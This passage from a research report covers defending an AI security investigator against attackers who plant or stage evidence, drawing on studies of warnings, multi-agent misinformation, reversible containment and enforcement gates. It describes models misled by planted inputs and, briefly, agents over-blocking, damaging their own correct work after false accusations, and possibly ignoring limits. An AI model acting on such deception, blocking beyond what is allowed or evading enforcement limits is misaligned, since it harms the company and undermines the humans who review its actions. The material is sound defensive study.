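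A company can measure whether its investigator stops at the right time. Bilal and colleagues suggest taking the share of cases with insufficient evidence in which the agent stops or escalates, and subtracting the same share for cases with sufficient evidence. In their invented example, these figures are 42 of 50 and 6 of 50, for a score of 0.72. An agent that always escalates scores 0, and so does one that never stops or escalates. Both figures are needed to interpret the score, because 36 of 50 and 0 of 50 would also give 0.72. Ambiguity-increasing deception should mainly make the agent stop or escalate more often when the evidence is sufficient, while misleading deception should mainly make it do so less often when the evidence is insufficient.

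### Warnings and the cost of suspicion

The cheapest countermeasure is to tell the investigator that someone may be trying to deceive it. The best evidence on how people respond comes from the Tularosa Study, which Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. In the study, 123 professional penetration testers, who attack networks to find their weaknesses, each spent a day on a copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but that no attack could break into. Some testers in each half read that there might be deception on the network. (The paper says at one point that the testers with decoys received this warning, but *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) makes clear that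 the researchers varied the two separately.)

The warning did not help testers avoid the decoys. Those who had read it aimed their main attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those who had not, and first touched a decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception. Only 11 of the warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others. The researchers attribute this to slower progress, though it could be a sign of better judgement.

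Only one tester correctly identified any decoys (honeypots). This tester had read the warning and also mistook several real machines for fakes, reporting that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

The 28 testers who read the warning but faced no decoys were like an investigator who suspects honest evidence. Some blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist, and one reported spending most of the day on false trails. The group reported an average of 4.8 successful attacks, compared with 8.4 among testers with neither warning nor decoys, but the study found no statistically significant effect of the warning alone.

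*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (Turner, Guidetti and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. In its model, which the researchers had not yet tested, an attacker engages a machine when their belief that it is valuable exceeds their doubt that it is genuine. A general warning would make the attacker more sceptical of every machine, including the real ones.

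The worked case shows the same effect. Suppose a warning makes the investigator count each factor of 9 as 3. When the planted items all point to the web server, the weights become 3:27:1:1, the web server's probability falls from 0.985 to 0.84, and the investigator escalates instead of acting wrongly. But when nobody has planted anything, the warning itself creates ambiguity by lowering the password's probability from 0.75 to 0.50 and raising the entropy from 1.21 to 1.79 bits.

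The investigator's decision depends on which evidence it doubts. If it discounts only what an intruder could have written, the probability of the password explanation reaches 0.95 in the untouched case, and the investigator acts correctly. If it also discounts the independent record, from a factor of 20 to about 4.5, the probability reaches only 0.82, and the investigator escalates a case that it would otherwise have solved.

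In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate a question after one or more of them had read a false passage. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the agents voted. When the passage was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting. The test with true passages fills a gap in the work of Wan and colleagues, whose main results on notes about deceptive intent came only from fabricated evidence. But the questions tested common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement, so a model that distrusted the passage could often rely on what it already knew. An investigator reading a company's logs cannot do that.

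A warning can also point to a specific weakness. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports a claim and alerts the model if none does. It raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The test mixed rumours with other claims, so a model could not score well by rejecting everything. Most of the claims concerned a single fact, such as a number or an identity, which one post can support. A verdict on an intrusion usually depends on several records together, so this monitor might flag sound conclusions too.

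Other experiments show how doubt can do damage. *Four Bridges* (2026) put models in a game where only one agent knew which room was deadly. In the 79 runs where this agent was honest, 44% of the agents that voiced scepticism about its warnings entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the rest, though this is only a correlation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents sometimes damaged their own correct work after a false accusation, but did so less often when saved evidence supported the work. An investigator should therefore probably save the records behind each conclusion, and a warning should name the sources to doubt rather than cast doubt on the whole case.

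### Acting before the case is settled

An undecided investigator can still act if the action is easy to reverse. Suppose, in the worked case, that each hour of access by the intruder costs the company $10,000, that a human will need an hour to open the case, and that blocking one entry route for that hour costs $1,000. Blocking a route is then worthwhile if the probability that the intruder is using it exceeds 0.1, instead of the 0.9 needed for a drastic action. With the items spread, each of the four routes has a probability of 0.25. Blocking all of them costs $4,000, compared with $10,000 for waiting, and locks the intruder out even though the investigator doesn't know which route is in use.

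With the items piled, the investigator gives the password a probability of 0.01, so it blocks only the web server. Its expected total cost is about $1,150, but the intruder still has the password, and the first hour costs the company $11,000. If the investigator then closes the case, no human looks at it and the losses continue. The deadline for human review should therefore apply to confident verdicts as well as undecided ones.

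The low threshold also gives an intruder a way to cause disruption. If false alarms led to four blocks every night for a month, the company would lose $120,000 even if nothing were stolen. The premature containments in OpenSec suggest that models might block too much even without deliberate false alarms. A weekly limit on automatic blocks would cap the damage, and a human would decide on any further blocks.

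A separate program should enforce these limits, because a deceived model might find reasons to ignore them. Bilal and colleagues describe a gate that allows an action only if policy permits it, the resulting system state is safe and the evidence passes an integrity check. An action based on staged events could meet all three conditions, so the gate limits the harm from a false story but may not detect it. They also suggest testing whether the system can undo its changes. In their example, 20 of 40 trial changes contain a fault, and the system should reverse those, recovering within 60 seconds, and leave the others alone.

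Bilal and colleagues judge a handover by whether the next person can identify the current hypothesis, what remains uncertain, what the agent has done, who is responsible for which system and the safe next step. To guard against misleading deception, the handover should also list the explanations the investigator rejected and the records that led it to reject them. Otherwise a tired reviewer may approve a confident report without questioning it. Bilal and colleagues found no study devoted to how people supervise such agents over long periods, so nobody knows how often reviewers would notice a false story.

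The table marks each effect as measured or inferred. None of the measurements comes from a test in which an investigator with query tools faced planted evidence in an intrusion.

| Countermeasure | Against ambiguity-increasing deception | Against misleading deception |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident records | Measured on ordinary faults: agents stopped blaming healthy services. | Measured: the system detected all altered stored records. Inferred: it misses staged events. |
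| Comparing logs, metrics and traces | Inferred: one altered source can trigger extra checks and add delay. | Inferred: exposes a story forged in one source, but not one that all sources support. |
| Filtering text that outsiders can write | Inferred: removes false explanations that depend on such text. | Measured on fault diagnosis: no repeated attack succeeded. |
| Verification against an independent channel | Measured by Zhang with one false report: accuracy rose from 50–72% to 100%. | Measured by Zhang with three agreeing false reports: accuracy rose from 0–8% to 84–88%. |
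| Discriminating tests with a stopping rule | Inferred: the tests prolong the case, and the stopping rule limits the delay. | Inferred: works if a test on an independent channel is compulsory. |
| General warning | Inferred: makes sound evidence doubtful and can add to the ambiguity. | Measured on general questions: recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting. |
| Reversible containment with a deadline for human review | Inferred: can lock the intruder out while the case is open, at the cost of some needless blocks. | Inferred: limits the loss only if a human also reviews confident verdicts. |
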